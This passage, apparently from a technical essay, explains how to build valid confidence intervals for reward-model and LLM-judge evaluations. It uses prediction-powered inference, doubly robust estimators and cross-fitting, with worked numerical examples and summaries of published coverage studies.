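
√(Var(f − z)/n + Var(f)/N).

With 500 human labels of variance 0.25, the labels alone give a standard error of √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022. If f − z has variance 0.16 and the reward model also makes 50,000 predictions of variance 0.09, the standard error falls to

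√(0.16/500 + 0.09/50,000) ≈ 0.018.

For an estimated win rate of 0.54, the 95% interval narrows from 0.496–0.584 to 0.505–0.575, so it no longer includes an even split. Matching this precision with labels alone would take about 777 comparisons. More predictions would hardly help, because the 500 labels account for nearly all the remaining uncertainty.

If the reward model overstates every win probability by 0.1, both averages rise by 0.1 and the estimate stays the same. Without the correction, the average of the 50,000 predictions would be wrong by 0.1, about 75 times its standard error of 0.0013.

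A bad reward model can widen the interval but doesn't invalidate it. If the predictions had the same variance but were unrelated to the labels, f − z would have variance 0.34 and the standard error would be 0.026, larger than with labels alone. Multiplying the predictions by a suitable weight avoids this, since a weight of zero leaves just the average of the labels.

Like the earlier intervals, this one doesn't correct annotators' shared mistakes. In the example of inattentive annotators, perfect intervals for the average win rates would still put B (64%) ahead of A (60%).

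### When the errors multiply

The correction is harder if the labeled sample differs from the population of interest, for example because annotators rated too few coding prompts. Each label then needs the same kind of weight w as in conformal prediction under covariate shift. The estimate becomes the average of f in the target population plus the average of ŵ(z − f) over the labels, where ŵ is the estimated weight. If μ is the true average label for a given case, the bias is

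E[(ŵ − w)(μ − f)],

averaged over the labeled population. The bias is zero if either the weights or the predictions are exactly right, so statisticians call such estimators doubly robust. When the weights are right, changing the reward model doesn't change the expected estimate at all. When both have small errors, the bias depends on the product of the errors. Estimators whose first-order sensitivity to these errors is zero are called orthogonal.

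Suppose the predictions and the weights each have a typical error of 0.1. The bias is then at most 0.01, whereas an uncorrected average could be off by 0.1. With a standard error of 0.018, a bias of 0.01 reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 91%. But if more labels cut the standard error to 0.004, the same bias would reduce coverage to about 29%. The product of the two errors therefore has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens if each error shrinks faster than 1/n^(1/4).

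Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, proved that neural networks can learn this fast. They used the networks' predictions to estimate average treatment effects, such as how much more customers spend if a retailer mails them a catalog. In simulations with 10,000 observations and 20 or 100 covariates, their nominal 95% intervals covered the true average effect between 90% and 96% of the time.

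In their application, averages were much more stable than individual predictions. They trained eight networks on data from 292,657 customers, two thirds of whom had been randomly chosen to receive a catalog. The estimated average effect of the catalog on spending ranged from $2.37 to $2.61, and each 95% interval extended about $0.33 to $0.35 to either side. But the share of customers predicted to spend less because of the catalog varied from 0.02% to 2.5%, depending on the network.

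The theorem doesn't apply directly to a large reward model. It covers feedforward networks, and its main version requires the true function to have more bounded derivatives than it has inputs. For an embedding with 2,048 entries, that means at least 2,049 derivatives, far more than anyone could justify assuming.

### Cross-fitting uses every label twice

The correction also fails if the reward model has memorized the labels used to measure its errors. In the win-rate example, f − z would be zero for all 500 labels, so the estimate would equal the uncorrected average, with a standard error of 0.0013. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that validity depends on making the predictions independently of the data used for inference.

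A reward model trained earlier on other data meets this condition. Otherwise, developers can use cross-fitting:

1. Divide the 500 labels into five groups of 100, keeping labels from the same prompt or annotator together.
2. For each group, train a reward model on the other 400 labels, including any fine-tuning of the encoder.
3. Use that model to compute f − z for the 100 labels it hasn't seen, and its average prediction on the unlabeled prompts.
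4. Correct each model's average with its own group of labels, then average the five results.

Cross-prediction uses every label for both training and correction, but never for the same model. Zrnic and Candès (2023) found in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that this consistently gives more power than reserving some labels only for training.

Cross-fitting works here because all five models have the same target, the policy's win rate, which doesn't depend on the encoder. Averaging the margins of one response pair over several encoders would instead mix different best linear rewards. Because the win rate doesn't depend on the encoder, the interval doesn't need a separate term for encoder uncertainty. A different encoder changes the size of the prediction errors, and so the interval's width.

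Farrell and colleagues don't use cross-fitting because they can prove that reusing the data is harmless for their networks. One of their general error bounds grows with the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. For OPT-1.3B and 34,000 comparisons, this ratio is about 38,000, so the bound is useless and cross-fitting is the safer choice.

### What the embedding has to contain

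If developers choose at random which prompts to label, they know the sampling weights and need no assumption about the embedding. The embedding matters when they compare policies using logs in which users chose the language model.

Suppose half of all prompts are hard, and two models both earn average ratings of 0.4 on hard prompts and 0.8 on easy ones. If users send 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones to model A, and the rest to model B, A's logged average is 0.48 and B's is 0.72. Comparing ratings within each level of difficulty removes this false gap of 0.24. But if the encoder gives hard and easy prompts the same embedding, adjusting for the embedding does not remove the gap, and more logs only narrow the interval around it.

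Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, require that adjusting for a pretrained embedding give the same average outcome under each treatment as adjusting for the full text or image. In the example, the treatment is the choice of model. The embedding can therefore leave out a feature that affects ratings, as long as the feature doesn't also affect which model users choose. But an interval for one response can be wrong if the embedding leaves out any feature that affects quality.

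The covariates must contain the right information, and the error of a model trained on them must also shrink quickly enough as n grows. Statisticians often assume sparsity, meaning that only a few covariates matter. If k of the p covariates matter, the typical error of a sparse linear model is √(k log(p/k)/n), ignoring constants. With k = 10, p = 2,048 and n = 34,000, this is 0.04, which is below the 1/n^(1/4) threshold of 0.07. If all 2,048 covariates matter, the error is about √(p/n) ≈ 0.25, which is too large.

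However, sparsity isn't a reasonable assumption for an embedding, because it depends on the coordinates, and the rewards don't determine those. Rotating the embedding by 45 degrees turns a head with weights (1, 0) into one with weights (0.71, 0.71). Pretraining doesn't favor one rotation over another, and Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every invertible linear transformation destroys sparsity. The same objection applies to additive models and to decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time.

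They assume instead that the embeddings lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than each embedding has entries. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change the surface's dimension. For chest X-rays, they estimated a dimension of about 12 for embeddings with 1,024 entries. They also assume that the functions to be learned are built from simple pieces. For example, it is enough if each piece has two derivatives and at most three inputs. These assumptions are more plausible than sparsity but hard to check for a reward model.

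They tested the theory on film reviews with BERT embeddings, where a review's sentiment affected both a simulated treatment and its outcome. Cross-fitted estimates based on ordinary linear regression were unbiased and had good coverage, though this result comes from only five simulations. Those based on the lasso or random forests were biased. In the X-ray data, when the treatment and outcome depended on a more complex function of the embedding, only the cross-fitted estimator with neural networks gave valid intervals.

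Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) uses data in which each language model was equally likely to be assigned, and corrects a reward model's averages with a cross-fitted estimator.

### Measured coverage in model comparisons

Two recent studies measured coverage with and without a correction.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons on 1,000 to 3,000 prompts and estimated three kinds of ranking score. One of these, rank centrality, is the share of time a rater would spend on each model if they kept switching between models according to preference. The uncorrected and corrected intervals used the same machine-learning predictions.

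*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) estimated the mean quality of policies on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. A cheap language model and GPT-5 both scored every response. GPT-5's scores served as the reference, but each estimate used only some of them.

| Average | Study | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Frauen and colleagues | 15–20% | 94–97% |
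| Mean Bradley-Terry score | Frauen and colleagues | 5–9% | 85–90% |
| Rank centrality | Frauen and colleagues | 5–12% | 91–95% |
| Mean quality of a policy | Landesberg and Narayan | 0% | 93–99% |

All the intervals had a nominal level of 95%. The lower coverage for Bradley-Terry scores may come from their use of log odds, which change a lot with small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. The correction removes only the first-order part of this effect. Win rates are averages of the probabilities themselves, so they don't have this problem.

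Landesberg and Narayan's results also show that treating a fitted component as known can greatly reduce coverage. They converted the cheap scores to GPT-5's scale with a curve fitted to a small sample. Intervals that treated this curve as fixed had coverage of 15% to 52%. Coverage reached the level in the table only when they refitted the curve in every bootstrap sample and added the average remaining error to the estimate. The reference was another language model, so the intervals are for GPT-5's average score, which may differ from people's.

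### A new policy needs new labels

The coverage figures for mean quality exclude one policy that Landesberg and Narayan instructed to give bad, confusing answers. The curve fitted to the original policy overestimated that policy's mean quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the standard error of 0.018 from the earlier example, that would be 17 standard errors. The prompts were the same, but the new responses exposed different weaknesses in the cheap judge. Training a language model against a reward model can have the same effect.

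They recommend collecting about 50 to 200 new labels per policy and testing whether the average error is zero. Their other three policies passed, but passing is weak evidence when the sample is small. If the errors have variance 0.16, a test with 100 labels detects an average error of 0.05 only about 24% of the time. It is better to use the new labels to correct the estimate and include their sampling error in the interval, whether or not the test finds a problem.

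Reweighting old labels is a poor substitute when the policies differ a lot. In the same study, estimates based on reweighted responses ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their intervals covered the true value 99% of the time, but only because they were very wide. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines reweighting with predicted ratings and cross-fitting, which helps when the labeled sample is unrepresentative but still overlaps with the target population.

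Best-of-n is an exception because the weights can be calculated from each response's rank. Schweisthal and colleagues combine these weights with predicted rewards to estimate a best-of-n policy's mean reward from ratings of the original language model's responses. Their intervals are valid in large samples even if the reward predictions are wrong, but the weighting reduces precision. At n = 64, 1,000 ratings give an effective sample size of about 31, as with conformal prediction. If the errors have variance 0.16 at every rank, the standard error of the mean is about √(0.16/31) ≈ 0.07. That is imprecise but usable, whereas the conformal intervals for some single selected responses are infinite.

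### Which decisions need only an average?

| Decision | What the interval has to cover |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a new policy | Its mean reward or its win rate against the old one |
| How many responses to sample in best-of-n | The mean reward for each n |
| When to stop reinforcement learning | The mean reward at each checkpoint |
| Which of 64 responses to show a user | The reward of each response |
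| How much to penalize a response in training | The reward of that response |
| Whether one answer is safe to send without review | The reward of that answer |

For the first three decisions, developers can get valid intervals without trusting the embedding. If they use the same labels to pick the best of several policies, they still have to correct for that selection. Schweisthal and colleagues do this with lower bounds that hold for every candidate n at once. They choose the n with the highest lower bound on the improvement, and keep the original policy if no bound is above zero.

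Training is a mixed case because its objective is an average, but a penalty for uncertain rewards requires an uncertainty estimate for each response. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a doubly robust correction to the objective to reduce the bias from a wrong preference model. Even when the average is correct, individual rewards can have large errors. If a reward model overrates half of the responses by 0.3 and underrates the rest by 0.3, its average is exactly right, but it steers training toward the overrated half.

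Averages over smaller groups reveal some of these errors but need more labels. If 5% of prompts are medical, 500 random labels include about 25 medical ones. With an error variance of 0.16, the standard error for that group is at least √(0.16/25) = 0.08, more than four times the overall one. The smaller the group, the more the developer has to rely on the embedding to borrow information from other responses. The developer can instead have many annotators judge the same pair, which makes its preference probability an average too, but this is practical only for a few important pairs.
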